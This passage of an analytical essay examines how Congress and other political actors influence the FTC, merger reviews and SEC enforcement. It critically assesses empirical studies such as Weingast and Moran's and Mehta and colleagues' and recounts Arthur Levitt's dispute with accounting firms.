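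| Funeral homes | Writing a rule on prices and sales methods | Narrowed the rule to price disclosure and a short list of abuses |
| Insurers | Studying the cost of life insurance | Barred studies of insurance unless a commerce committee asked for one |
| Bodies that set product standards | Writing a rule on standards and certification | Barred the FTC from issuing it under the 1975 law |
| Farmers' cooperatives | Investigating cooperatives | Barred spending on conduct that a 1922 law exempts from antitrust |
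| Trademark owners | Seeking to cancel the Formica trademark as a generic word | Barred spending on such petitions |

The Act helped funeral directors, insurance agents and farmers, who have votes in nearly every district, as Stigler's theory would predict. The trademark clause came closer to helping a single company, because the case against Formica had prompted it. But the Act did not stop the suits against the oil companies and cereal makers, although those suits threatened far larger firms.

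In 1982 Congress used its new legislative veto to cancel an FTC rule on used cars, and the Supreme Court struck down the veto power a year later. Weingast and Moran had doubted that the veto would make agencies more obedient to Congress as a whole. Legislative vetoes were already in 193 statutes, and the one systematic study of them had found that they mainly increased the power of committees.

### Weingast and Moran's test

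Most commentators in 1979 treated the FTC as a runaway agency that Congress had finally noticed. They pointed out that Congress held few oversight hearings, approved appointments and budgets with little scrutiny, and often knew little of what its agencies did. Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, compare this view, that agencies act independently of the legislature, with the hypothesis of congressional dominance, that Congress controls what agencies do. Both hypotheses predict little visible oversight, so the scarcity of hearings cannot decide between them.

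The second hypothesis rests on a model in which members of Congress want re-election and therefore seek seats on the committees that matter most to their voters. Each committee has a near-monopoly over its subject, so its members, especially the chairman, have more power over an agency than the rest of Congress does. They can influence the agency through its budget, the threat of hostile hearings or legislation, and a say in who runs it. If the model is right, the mix of cases an agency brings should change as the preferences of its subcommittee change.

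Weingast and Moran measured those preferences using the scores that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal campaign group, gives members of Congress each year for voting its way on selected bills. A high score meant that a senator would probably support an active FTC. The scores alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of senators' votes on FTC matters, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how lopsided the votes were. If three-quarters of the votes had gone one way, guessing that every senator voted with the majority would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

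They then examined three types of case from 1964 to 1976:

- Truth in Lending cases, about whether lenders disclosed the cost of credit, which consumer activists favoured.
- Robinson-Patman cases, a mainstay of the FTC in the 1950s.
- Cases about the labelling of fur, wool and textiles, another staple of the old agency.

Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article, describes the method as a logit model, which estimates how the probability of an outcome varies with other factors. A simplified version for Truth in Lending would be:

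log [p / (1 − p)] = a + b × (subcommittee's score) + c × (chairman's score)

Here p is the share of the FTC's cases that concern lending, and positive values of b and c mean that more liberal senators are associated with more lending cases. Suppose that lending cases make up 20 per cent of the total and b is 0.03, an invented value. A fall of 31 points in the subcommittee's score would then cut the share to about 9 per cent if the chairman's score stayed the same.

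Weingast and Moran found a strong positive relationship between the subcommittee's score and the share of Truth in Lending cases, and the chairman's score reinforced it. The other two types of case also followed the subcommittee's preferences, with fewer Robinson-Patman cases when its senators were more liberal. The subcommittee's average score fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in 1979, while the whole Senate's fell from 46 to 38. Weingast and Moran argue that the FTC had cooperated with its overseers for a decade before those overseers changed, and that the new committee used the hearings and penalties of 1979 to 1981 to reverse the old one's policies.

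The estimates support this explanation less firmly than they seem to. The subcommittee's average score has only one value a year, so there were just 13 values to compare with the FTC's cases, however many it brought. The estimates also stop in 1976, before the turnover, so they cannot test Weingast and Moran's prediction that the later fall in scores would cause a drastic cut in lending cases.

The lending cases pose another difficulty. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, so the FTC had no such cases to bring in the early years of the period. Clarkson and Muris note that Congress then set aside money specifically for enforcing the act in fiscal 1969 and 1970. Congressional influence therefore caused part of the growth in these cases, but that influence was open and undisputed, while the study set out to find silent influence.

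Turnover also cannot explain all of the fall in scores. The old members had already left by 1977, but the subcommittee's average was still 11 points above the Senate's and fell sharply only over the next two years. Some senators must have changed how they voted, as Ford did. He was chairman by 1977, and the chairman's score fell from 50 to 32.

### Firms in committee members' districts

Weingast and Moran studied categories of cases, so their work shows little about whether a particular firm could count on its senator for help. Richard Posner, a law professor who served on the bar association's committee, had argued in a 1969 article that members of Congress would press the FTC on behalf of companies in their districts. Faith, Leavens and Tollison tested this idea in *Antitrust Pork Barrel* (1982) by comparing the outcomes of FTC cases with the membership of the committees that oversaw the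 agency. They found that firms in committee members' districts fared better than others.

Posner's idea bears more directly on selective enforcement than anything in Weingast and Moran's work, but a later test did not support it. In *The Political Economy of Federal Trade Commission Administrative Decision Making*, Coate and Kleit (1995) examined 70 merger challenges that the commission decided between 1956 and 1992 after a full trial before an FTC judge. The commission ruled against the companies in 50 of them. Companies with a committee link won less often, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. The link made no measurable difference once Coate and Kleit controlled for the strength of each case and the make-up of the commission.

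Coate and Kleit's study is a weak test of protection for two reasons. First, its sample contains only cases that reached a final decision, after staff had recommended them, commissioners had voted to bring them and a judge had heard them, usually over several years. A case dropped because of a senator's influence would probably have been dropped long before then, and so would not be in the sample. Second, they counted a firm as linked when any committee member came from the state where it had its headquarters, even if a House member's own district was hundreds of miles away. Such loose matching hides real effects. Although the two studies conflict, the later one cannot show that the earlier result was wrong for cases at an earlier stage.

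Anecdotal evidence of congressional influence can also be unreliable. The economist and lawyer Fred McChesney claimed that the FTC delayed Mobil's attempt to take over Marathon Oil, an Ohio company, in 1981 because Senator Howard Metzenbaum of Ohio wanted to keep Marathon out of outsiders' hands. Baer and Balto (1999), in *The Politics of Federal Antitrust Enforcement*, reply that a federal judge blocked the bid in a lawsuit Marathon had filed, and that Marathon then sold itself to U.S. Steel, another company from outside Ohio. Baer and Balto had both held senior posts at the FTC and had an interest in its reputation, but the court's decision is a matter of record.

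### Moe's objections

In 1987 the political scientist Terry Moe published the fullest attack on the theory of congressional dominance. According to *Moe*, Wikisum's summary of the article, he praised the theory's supporters for progress towards a general theory of political institutions. But he thought they had assumed that Congress controlled agencies and then illustrated how it might do so, which does not show that it does.

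Moe argued that the statistical results were spurious. Several things changed together between 1964 and 1976: consumers organized, Congress passed new laws, the agency's budget grew and the bar association told the FTC to stop wasting its time. Any of these could have altered both the subcommittee's voting and the agency's cases. Weingast's earlier paper, *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (1978), offers such an explanation. It holds that agencies serve consumers while a mass movement makes the issue matter at elections, and drift back towards the industry when public interest fades. On that account, senators and officials both respond to voters.

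Coate and Kleit found that the Senate's apparent effect on the FTC's merger decisions disappeared when they allowed for a change in legal standards. The FTC ruled against the companies in 92 per cent of the cases it decided under a liberal Senate subcommittee and in only 45 per cent under a conservative one, which looks like strong evidence for Weingast and Moran. However, the Supreme Court had made merger cases harder for the government to win in 1974, shortly before the subcommittee turned conservative, so the effect of the legal change could easily be mistaken for congressional control.

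Moe's second complaint was that an agency has to satisfy the president, the White House budget office, both chambers of Congress and its own factions, as well as one subcommittee. The FTC's revival, he argued, began with Nixon's two chairmen, and many members of Congress resisted it because they were losing jobs to hand out. The Robinson-Patman cases also fit his argument. Kirkpatrick's committee had condemned these price-discrimination cases before he became chairman. If the agency then brought fewer of them, that earlier criticism would be enough to explain the drop, without reference to senators' voting records.

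Commissioners and staff also influenced the FTC's cases. Coate and Kleit found that commissions with more Republicans were less likely to rule against a merger, and that commissioners who had voted to bring a case were more likely to uphold it later. Robert Katzmann, who interviewed FTC staff for a book in 1980, found that lawyers preferred short cases because they wanted trial experience, while economists, who stayed longer, preferred slow cases that challenged the structure of whole industries. Officials could also start a major programme on their own initiative, as Liebeler's task force shows.

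Moe also doubted that the three levers worked as the theory required:

- A budget cut is a poor punishment for an agency that is enforcing a law too little, because it will then enforce the law even less.
- New legislation is hard to pass, so a threat to pass it is often empty.
- The president, rather than Congress, chooses the heads of agencies, and the Senate usually approves them.

Clarkson and Muris had similarly argued that Congress could not stop any one of the FTC's hundreds of activities by changing the agency's total budget. It would have had to study the activity itself.

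### Replies to Moe

According to Wikisum, Weingast and Moran's original statistics had serious problems, and they redid the analysis with the political scientist Randall Calvert in 1986. The new analysis answers doubts about the arithmetic, but recalculating with data from the same few years cannot separate causes that changed at the same time.

Weingast and Moran argued that committees exert their influence while the White House is still choosing a nominee, which is why confirmation hearings look perfunctory. Pertschuk's move from the Commerce Committee's staff to the chairmanship fits this argument, though Carter still had to choose him. In 1989 Calvert, Mathew McCubbins and Weingast responded to the complaint about several masters with a model in which the president and Congress both influence the choice of an agency's head and can both overturn its decisions. In that model an agency may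 look independent because the politicians picked someone who already agreed with them. This was a large concession, since a theory in which presidents share control is no longer a theory of dominance by a subcommittee.

The economist Kenneth Elzinga argues more strongly for the influence of individuals in his comment on Tollison (1985), in *Public Choice and Antitrust*. James Miller, whom President Reagan made chairman in 1981, took the FTC in a new direction under the same statutes and budget process, and even tried to shrink its budget. But Republicans had won the Senate in the election that made Reagan president, so its committees had changed too. Miller's chairmanship therefore shows that the agency could change direction quickly, but not who caused the change.

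Studies that use hearings to measure congressional pressure may also mistake correlation for causation. McChesney and two colleagues found that the FTC brought more merger cases in the 1980s after Congress had held more hearings. Baer and Balto objected that a harmful merger is likely to attract hearings, press coverage and a lawsuit without any of them causing the others.

### The punishment of 1980

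If the FTC had correctly judged what its overseers wanted, Congress would not have needed to close it or rewrite its powers. Weingast and Moran recognized this objection and called the clash an unusual and temporary disharmony. They argued that the subcommittee had changed abruptly and that the agency, with many proceedings under way, could not adjust at once. They added that Pertschuk may have been unusually stubborn or short-sighted.

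The delay is a fair explanation for the funeral rule, which the FTC had begun in 1975. It works much less well for children's advertising, the proposal that did the agency the most damage. The FTC opened that proceeding in 1978, more than a year after the turnover, and its chairman, Pertschuk, knew the Commerce Committee better than almost any outsider could. A defender of the theory could point out that the subcommittee was still fairly liberal in 1977 and that Pertschuk was following the senators then serving on it. That is plausible, but it means that the turnover no longer explains the clash, and that an agency that takes years to write a rule cannot follow a committee whose views change within two years.

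The FTC's budget is also hard to reconcile with close congressional control. In fiscal 1980, while both chambers were attacking the agency, Congress gave it only 1.8 per cent less than the president had requested. Congress punished the agency by missing a deadline and passing a new statute, slow and public measures that a controlling committee should rarely need. Writing that year, Clarkson and Muris concluded that Congress's power over the FTC was ineffective except when the political climate turned hostile, which they thought rare.

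Congress kept some control over the FTC. After it punished the agency, the commissioners took two steps that the Senate consumer subcommittee wanted. In December 1980 they sent the subcommittee's leading members, Wendell Ford and John Danforth, a statement that narrowed what the FTC would treat as an "unfair" practice and emphasized substantial injury to consumers. In 1981 they abandoned the children's advertising rule.

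These events best fit the version Moe drew from his opponents' logic, in which Congress enforces the outer limits of what an agency may do and leaves it a wide range of choices within them. The limits became visible only when the FTC crossed them by threatening the advertisers and small businesses that could reach the most members of Congress. The FTC's two largest antitrust targets gained little from the Act. The commission dropped the oil suit in 1981 and the cereal suit in 1982, by its own decision, after both the presidency and the Senate had changed parties.

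## Merger reviews, 1998-2010

Researchers studying the FTC of the 1970s could not determine whether a committee member's support protected individual companies, because they mostly saw cases the agency had already decided to bring. Mergers leave a fuller record, because the government must respond to every large deal that companies report, even if only by letting a deadline pass. Using that record, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2020) concluded in *The Politics of M&A Antitrust* that companies with a senator or local representative on the judiciary committees received more favorable merger reviews. Their 2017 working paper gives the detailed estimates.

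### From filing to clearance

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report a planned merger above a certain size to both the FTC and the Justice Department, and to wait before completing it. In 2016 the rule covered any deal worth more than $312.6 million. It also covered deals above $78.2 million if one company had sales or assets of more than $156.3 million and the other more than $15.6 million. The two agencies agree on which of them will handle the review, usually the one that knows the industry better.

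That agency has 30 days to demand more information, which lawyers call a second request, or let the deal go ahead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act*. It can let the deal go ahead by ending the wait early or by letting the 30 days run out. Companies have to ask for early termination. The agencies granted between 73 and 81 per cent of these requests over most of the past decade, according to the American Action Forum's *Changes in Merger Policy Yet to Translate Into Increased Enforcement*, but they suspended early termination in February 2021.

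A second request adds at least another 30 days. The agency may then close its review, accept a remedy such as the sale of some assets, or oppose the deal. The FTC cleared Vertex Pharmaceuticals' 2001 purchase of Aurora Biosciences 68 days after the announcement. Dow Chemical waited more than six months for permission to buy Rohm & Haas and had to sell some assets. Zebra Technologies and Fargo Electronics abandoned their merger after eight months, when FTC staff told them the commission would not clear it as proposed.

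The filing rule lets researchers count the companies that officials let through as well as those they stopped, but companies still choose which deals to propose. *The Evolution of Judicial Standards* (Macher, Mayo and colleagues, 2022) points out that selection happens again when an agency picks deals to challenge and when only some challenges reach court. It also cites Clougherty and Seldeslachts, who found that changes in the government's chances of winning in court did not alter the number or mix of mergers proposed. That is some reason to think companies don't adjust their plans much to the likely outcome of a review.

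Earlier studies had examined whether politics affected the FTC's general readiness to fight mergers. *Bureaucracy and Politics in FTC Merger Challenges* (Coate, Higgins and McChesney, 1990) found that political pressure mattered as well as the facts of the case, though Baer and Balto disputed its result on congressional hearings. *A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Coate, 2002) examined mergers that the FTC evaluated between 1983 and 2000 and concluded that the president sets the agenda within limits acceptable to Congress. Neither study was designed to test whether a company in a powerful senator's state did better than a similar company in another state.

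### The deals and the measure of influence

Mehta and colleagues collected 1,013 mergers between listed American companies in which the buyer took full ownership and the government finished its review. The median deal was worth $584 million. They scored each review's outcome from 1 to 4, with higher scores for more trouble for the deal.

| Score | How the review ended | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early termination of the wait | 479 |
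| 2 | Later clearance without conditions | 480 |
| 3 | Clearance with conditions | 48 |
| 4 | Agency moved to block the deal | 6 |

They also counted the days from the announcement of a deal to the government's decision. The median was 104 days and the average 139.

They measured a company's influence by its legislators' combined years on the two judiciary committees. One standard deviation of this measure, a typical difference between companies, was 11.5 years for buyers. That is slightly less than the 13 years that the average senator on the committee had served. They then estimated, in simplified form:

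trouble = b × years of committee service + deal characteristics + state, industry and year effects

An ordered probit model represents "trouble" as a hidden scale, with three cut-off points separating the four outcomes. A negative b means that longer committee service is associated with an easier review. The deal characteristics include the deal's value, the companies' market share and their direct lobbying of the antitrust agencies. The state effects remove any lasting advantage of companies from a particular state, such as California, so the estimates depend on changes in committee service over time.

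Political help should matter most when a merger is at risk, so Mehta and colleagues separated out 547 "high scrutiny" deals, in which the companies sold competing products or came from industries that trade heavily with each other. Committee service made no measurable difference to the other 466 deals.

### Buyers, targets and unwelcome bids

Buyers with more senior representation in Congress had easier reviews, while targets with more senior representation had harder ones. Targets might have had harder reviews because members of Congress opposed takeovers of local companies, since buyers often cut local jobs. Or members might have supported whatever the local company wanted, and some targets did not want to be bought. If members were protecting jobs, they should have resisted friendly and hostile takeovers alike.

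The table shows the changes associated with one extra standard deviation of committee service in high-scrutiny deals. The last column gives the change in review length, recalculated from the model's coefficients.

| Company with the link | Type of bid | Chance of early termination | Review length as reported | Review length recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All | 12.1% higher | 5.8 days shorter | 18% shorter |
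| Target | All | 8.1% lower | 3.6 days longer | 13% longer |
| Buyer | Hostile | 19.3% higher | 7.6 days shorter | 22% shorter |
| Target | Hostile | 14.1% lower | 13 days longer | 56% longer |
| Buyer | Friendly | 1.1% higher | 6 days shorter | 18% shorter |
| Target | Friendly | 3.9% higher | 13 days shorter | 35% shorter |

Reviews went against the bidder when a well-represented target was resisting, and went faster when the target had agreed to the sale. This fits the idea that members backed the company's own wishes. (One passage of the working paper, which ProMarket quoted, reverses the signs for early termination. The estimates themselves point in the direction given here.)

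The changes in review length that Mehta and colleagues reported are too small, apparently because of an arithmetic slip. The model uses the natural logarithm of the number of days. Each year of committee service by the buyer's members of Congress lowers that logarithm by 0.017, so 11.5 years lower it by 0.195. Raising e to the power −0.195 gives 0.82, so the review is 18 per cent shorter, or about 18 days for the median deal. They reported 4.2 per cent, which is 0.195 divided by 4.63, the average logarithm. The same division reproduces their other figures for days. They wondered why the effect on duration was so modest and suggested that officials might delay an announcement to look thorough, but the correct conversion removes most of the puzzle.

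The 12.1 per cent figure seems to be a proportional increase, because the coefficient implies a rise of about six percentage points, from roughly 47 deals in 100 to 53.

The split between friendly and hostile bids is the most revealing result and also the least secure. Mehta and colleagues treated a deal as hostile unless it was recorded as friendly, which put a quarter of the sample in the hostile group. Only 126 of these were high-scrutiny deals, which is few for a model that also estimates separate effects for states, years and industries. The counts are also inconsistent. The main results include 547 high-scrutiny deals, but the friendly and hostile groups together include only 481, and the other 66 appear among the low-scrutiny deals.

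Some of the descriptive figures conflict as well. The median buyer had no committee member but eight years of committee service, which should also be zero. In a supplementary test, targets with senior representation were "275%" less likely to receive early termination, but a probability can't fall by more than 100%. These problems appear in the 2017 draft, which Mehta and colleagues revised before publication. They don't overturn the main regressions, but they are a reason to trust the direction of the results more than their size.

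### Departures and other committees

To get closer to cause and effect, Mehta and colleagues examined 252 mergers by companies whose member of Congress had left a judiciary committee for an unrelated reason. The mergers took place within two years before or after the departure. They compared these with 190 mergers of similar value in similarly concentrated industries, whose buyers had kept their member. After a departure, reviews became about 4 per cent longer relative to the comparison group, and 13 per cent longer for high-scrutiny deals. ProMarket described reviews as "much longer", which overstates a difference of four or five days on the median deal. Outcomes also worsened, although the result for the full group falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

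All of the measurable effect came from 12 departures by senior members, while 13 departures by junior members had no detectable effect. This is expected if influence grows with seniority, but it also means that the causal claim depends on 12 events.

Links to other powerful committees had no effect, which helps narrow down how influence might work. Mehta told ProMarket that politicians have three levers over the antitrust agencies: funding, hearings and the Senate's votes on nominees. A separate test of the appropriations committees, which decide the funding, found no effect. House members seemed to help about as much as senators, although the House has no vote on nominees. Hearings, the threat of legislation and private contact are therefore the likelier routes. The Senate Judiciary Committee held 72 meetings on mergers and antitrust between 2002 and 2010, so officials had regular reason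 to think about its members.

The advantage in high-scrutiny deals was larger in years when the company's committee member faced re-election. Members may have intervened more in those years, or officials may have anticipated what members wanted because they knew an election was coming. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Lobbying and contributions

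Companies in contested takeovers spent more on politics as the review approached. In hostile deals, the average buyer's spending on lobbying rose from about $230,000 two years before the review to $340,000 in the review year for Congress, and from $31,000 to $50,000 for the two agencies. Targets spent less, but more than doubled their lobbying of the agencies, from $14,000 to $32,000. Contributions to judiciary committee members rose by 10.5 per cent among buyers and 17.4 per cent among targets. Fidrmuc, Roosenboom and Zhang (2018), in *Antitrust merger review costs and acquirer lobbying*, also found that buyers lobby regulators around the time they announce a deal.

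In hostile, high-scrutiny deals, an extra $198,000 of congressional lobbying by the buyer was associated with a 19.6 per cent higher chance that the review would end early. An extra $26,000 of lobbying by the target was associated with an 11.3 per cent lower chance. The patterns were similar for contributions and for companies that had once employed a committee member.

These results are weaker evidence of influence than the departures. A company that spends heavily on lobbyists probably also hires better antitrust lawyers and economists, who would speed up a review without help from Congress. Disclosure rules also don't require companies to name the legislators they lobbied, so the lobbying may have targeted members with no role in antitrust. But a company that expects a difficult review has more reason to lobby, which would make lobbying look less effective than it is.

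### What early termination measures

The government cleared 959 of the 1,013 deals without conditions, so most of the variation in the scores is between early termination and later unconditional clearance. The second category mixes deals that waited out the 30 days with deals that went through a long second request. If a harmless merger clears on day 15 instead of day 30, the companies gain two weeks and consumers lose nothing. Well-advised companies may also ask for early termination more often, and a company that never asks cannot receive a score of 1.

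The measure of review time has a similar weakness because it runs from the announcement of a deal, not from the filing. A buyer that files within a week of the announcement will seem to have had a quicker review than one that takes two months to file, even if officials spent the same time on both.

The strongest version of the claim, that committee links help the most anticompetitive mergers, depends on the high-scrutiny label. But high-scrutiny deals had almost the same average score as the others, 1.64 against 1.63. If the label identified harmful mergers, the agencies should have imposed more conditions on them. The label may be a poor guide to harm, or companies may have already abandoned the worst deals.

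The sample excludes mergers that companies dropped before the review ended, some probably after private warnings, and this could bias the results either way. If officials warned off companies without connections but let connected ones proceed, the remaining deals would understate the favouritism. If a friendly senator's office told local companies early that a deal would be refused, and they quietly withdrew, connected companies would seem to have had fewer refusals than they really did.

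Even the 48 remedies do not reliably indicate harm. In an FTC working paper, Coate, Kleit and Bustamante found that companies facing a merger challenge often had strong incentives to settle regardless of the merits. A company may, for example, sell a factory to avoid a year's delay.

Companies represented in Congress by senior committee members probably had faster and smoother reviews. The results do not show that the agencies approved mergers they would otherwise have blocked, since the agencies moved to block only six deals in the whole sample. Coate and Kleit, who studied the FTC's decisions after full trials, found little evidence that outside politics affected those decisions.

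### Whether helping a constituent is improper

A company waiting for clearance risks a fall in its share price and a delay in combining the two businesses. When members of Congress help a local employer get a prompt answer on a harmless deal, they are doing something close to what they do for veterans with overdue appeals. The working paper takes no position on whether the influence did harm, and says it may have reduced friction in the process. The published version is more critical, concluding that politics "adversely interferes" with the agencies' independence.

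The legal test for a merger is whether it may substantially lessen competition, and a headquarters in a senator's state has no bearing on that. Customers across the country would pay any higher prices, and most of them have no representative on the committee. The pattern in hostile bids is the hardest to defend, because a slower review helps the target's managers keep control of a company that its shareholders might prefer to sell. If officials helped resisting targets because of a committee seat, they treated similar deals differently for a reason unrelated to competition.

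More recent allegations concern influence through the White House, which a study of committee seats would miss because a company with allies there would not need a senator on the Judiciary Committee. In a letter with other lawmakers, the Democratic senators Warren and Klobuchar asked the Justice Department's inspector general to examine possible corruption in the department's antitrust work, including pressure to serve President Trump's personal agenda. Researchers also could not simply extend the 1998-2010 analysis past February 2021, when the agencies suspended early termination, because most of its scores depended on that outcome.

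## The Securities and Exchange Commission

In the autumn of 2000, members of Congress warned SEC chairman Arthur Levitt that his agency might lose its funding if it adopted a rule that the largest accounting firms opposed. Levitt later described these warnings in detail and named some of the people who gave them, whereas researchers usually have to infer congressional pressure from its results, as they did with merger reviews.

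Levitt wanted to stop accounting firms from selling ten kinds of service, including some consulting, to companies whose accounts they audited. A firm that earns large consulting fees from a client has a reason not to challenge the client's figures. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than $1 million a week. Two of the five largest firms offered to work with Levitt. The other three, including Andersen, told him they would fight the rule in Congress and the courts, according to FRONTLINE's *Arthur Levitt* (2002), an interview for American public television.

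In April 2000 the House Commerce Committee (2000), which oversaw the SEC, sent Levitt several pages of questions about accounting and raised the possibility of hearings. He said the questions tied up the agency for weeks. SEC staff earned about a third less than staff at the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, and some members of the committee told him that his staff would not get equal pay while he pursued the rule. Late in the session, members began to warn him about a rider. One version would cut off the SEC's funding if it went ahead with the rule. Another would stop it from acting for six months, and they knew Levitt would have left by then. Three of the committee's leaders, Thomas Bliley, Michael Oxley and Billy Tauzin, told him he would face a rider and advised him to reach an agreement with the accountants, but they never said they would propose the rider themselves.

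Letters from the time support part of this account. On 16 October Levitt wrote to congressional leaders and the members of four committees, asking them not to intervene (SEC, 2000). Nine days later he wrote to Representative John Dingell that Henry Bonilla, a Texas Republican, planned to attach a six-month delay to the bill that funded the labour, health and education departments. Levitt did not mention the broader threat to the agency's funding in either letter, and the main evidence for it is his own recollection.

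The SEC adopted a weaker rule that let auditors keep their information technology work for a client if they disclosed it to the client's audit committee. Levitt said he would not have accepted this compromise without the threats, but his letter to Dingell also said he was determined to find a consensus with the profession. In the SEC Historical Society's *Interview with Arthur Levitt* (2013), Levitt recalled that President Clinton had let it be known he would veto any bill cutting the SEC's budget over the dispute. That promise offered less protection against a rider, because a president may have to veto funding for several departments to stop one.

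Levitt had backed down once before, without the threat of a rider. In the mid-1990s the private board that sets American accounting standards wanted companies to count stock options as an expense, and hundreds of chief executives came to his office to object. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, he feared a law that would curb the board and urged it to drop the idea. He later decided that such a law had been very unlikely and called his retreat probably his biggest mistake at the SEC. Levitt acted in anticipation of punishment, as officials do under the theory of congressional dominance, but he overestimated the risk. He also learned that some pressure was only for show, as when one congressman told him not to pay much attention to a letter the congressman had felt obliged to write.

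The SEC collects large fees from the financial industry but can spend only what Congress appropriates. Levitt and several other chairmen asked Congress to let the agency keep its fees. In 1994, Senate Republicans opposed such a plan because it would weaken congressional oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funding Bill Mired in SEC Budget Dispute* (1994). In ProPublica's *Former SEC Chairman Sees Financial Reform as Changes on the Margins*, one former chairman gave another reason, that members of the appropriations committees can raise campaign money from both sides of every issue that comes before them.

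### Contributions, lobbying and penalties

The disputes over auditors and stock options concerned rules for every company, but accounting scholars have also looked for similar influence over the SEC's treatment of individual companies. In *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, Correia (2014) found that companies and executives with long-term political ties, built through contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC action and paid lower penalties when they did. Contributions to politicians in a strong position to press the SEC had a larger effect than other contributions.

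Velikonja (2015), in *Politics in Securities Enforcement*, quotes Correia's main estimates. Among companies that had restated their accounts, an extra $4 million of long-term lobbying reduced the estimated probability of enforcement from 8.12 to 4.01 per cent. An extra $100,000 in contributions over five years went with an 11 per cent fall in monetary penalties and a 12.9 per cent fall in the probability that an executive would be banned from running public companies. (Velikonja's main text credits the halved risk to contributions, but the estimate she cites concerns lobbying.)

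Studying companies that restated their accounts reduces the problem of unseen violations, because each has admitted an error. But some errors are honest and others are fraud, and politically connected companies may make more of the honest kind. They may also hire better lawyers. To deal with such differences, Correia predicted each company's political spending from that of similarly sized companies in the same industry. This method works only if the industry's spending has no other connection with enforcement. It fails if, for example, political trouble leads a whole industry both to lobby and to change its accounting.

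Velikonja also describes a study by Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu, who found that companies that lobbied went longer than others before their fraud was detected, and spent more on lobbying while the fraud was under way. As with mergers, that pattern would make lobbying look less effective than it is.

Executives' own contributions show a similar pattern, though this evidence, too, is only correlational. *Negation of Sanctions* finds that, among executives accused of fraud, an extra $10,000 a year in political contributions is associated with a fine smaller by 1.88 per cent of annual pay and a ban 53 days shorter. For the average executive in the sample, who earned $3.2 million a year, the smaller fine is worth about $60,000 and the shorter ban more than $450,000.

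### Local companies and lost elections

Members of the congressional committees that oversee the SEC may have an electoral reason to protect local companies from it. *Politician careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct* (Mehta and Zhao, 2020) found that these members were 31 per cent more likely to lose a re-election campaign after a local company faced SEC enforcement for financial misconduct. The increase is relative, so a member with a 6 per cent chance of losing would then have a chance of about 8 per cent.

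Mehta and Zhao found that the timing of enforcement announcements around these members' elections "appears opportunistic". Companies in their districts were also less likely to face enforcement than other companies, and received smaller penalties when they did. The lower likelihood of enforcement and the smaller penalties are stronger evidence of protection than the timing, which may show only that announcements were delayed.

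The election result gives members a motive to keep the SEC away, but it doesn't show that enforcement itself lost them votes. Accounting fraud can wipe out local jobs and savings, and voters might punish their representative for those losses even if the SEC did nothing. In that case a member would gain little from keeping the agency away, but might still try.

Jonas Heese offered a different explanation for the leniency in *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (2015), a summary of his paper on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. He argued that political influence on the SEC may reflect voters' interests, even where a company has no political connections. According to Velikonja, he found that the agency was less likely to prosecute large employers, especially if they had headquarters in closely fought states during presidential election years or if the local representative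 sat on a committee overseeing the SEC. As with mergers, the harm from protecting local jobs would fall on people elsewhere.

### More questions for connected companies

Besides bringing enforcement cases, the SEC has been required by law since 2002 to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. When the reviewers have questions, they send a comment letter, and the company must answer until they are satisfied. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, examined these letters for 5,848 companies from 2005 to 2012 (33,084 annual observations). If political connections protected companies from the agency as a whole, connected companies should have received fewer letters.

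Politically connected companies were more likely to receive comment letters from the SEC. Heese and colleagues matched companies that made political contributions with similar companies that did not, in the same year and under the same SEC review office. The contributors had a 38.5 per cent chance of receiving a letter, against 33.7 per cent for the others. Companies that lobbied had a 35.7 per cent chance, against 32.5 per cent for those that did not. Companies that lobbied the SEC directly, or were top contributors to members of its oversight committees, were even more likely to receive letters. Connected companies also faced questions on more topics, more rounds of correspondence and more involvement by senior staff.

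Connected companies are mostly much larger than the rest, so the matched comparison includes only 768 of the 4,301 annual observations of contributors. However, Heese and colleagues obtained the same result from the full sample after adjusting for size, restatements, weak financial controls and many other factors.

Heese and colleagues think SEC reviewers probably treat political activity as a sign of risk. Companies that fix their accounts when reviewers question them may be less likely to face enforcement later, which would explain part of Correia's result without any favouritism. The researchers consider it unlikely that the reviewers and the enforcement division coordinate to protect connected companies, because a company with that much influence could avoid a public letter.

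But the two sets of results may differ because they cover different stages of the agency's work. The SEC's five commissioners, whom the president appoints, vote on enforcement cases but have no direct say over comment letters. A senator would help a company little by contacting a staff accountant about a footnote. The letters also became public during this period, and Hutton, Shu and Zheng later attributed the extra scrutiny to that disclosure. The comment letters are good evidence that connected companies do not control the whole agency, but they do not show whether a decision to drop a case was fair.

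Almost no outsider can study how SEC staff decide which inquiries to pursue. Between October 1992 and July 2010, staff opened 23,289 preliminary inquiries and closed 10,468 of them, about 45 per cent, without a full investigation. Velikonja wrote in 2015 that the agency kept these inquiries confidential and destroyed the evidence from the ones it closed at that stage.

### Judging an agency by its case count

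Velikonja found little evidence that politics decides individual cases, though she thinks the research on political contributions points to some leniency. She mainly argues that Congress influences the SEC through the figures the agency uses to defend its budget. Each year the SEC reports its performance to the appropriations and oversight committees, and it risks losing funding if it misses its targets. The figure it prefers is the number of enforcement actions it filed that fiscal year.

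This figure counts a minor case the same as a major one. Suppose an enforcement office has 120 months of staff time, a large accounting fraud takes 40 months and a case over a missing report takes one. The office can report three fraud cases, or it can report two fraud cases and 40 missing-report cases, for a total of 42. The missing-report cases are easier because the violation is one of strict liability, so the agency doesn't have to prove that anyone was dishonest or careless.

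The SEC brought 10 cases in 2002 against companies whose only known offence was failing to file reports, and more than 100 a year from 2010. Follow-on cases rose from 23 per cent of all its cases in 2000 to 33 per cent in 2014. In a follow-on case, the agency seeks a further penalty, such as a ban from the industry, against someone already punished for the same conduct. In fiscal 2013 it counted three cases against one man for a single violation. Velikonja found that, without the missing-report and follow-on cases, the total had stayed level since 2002.

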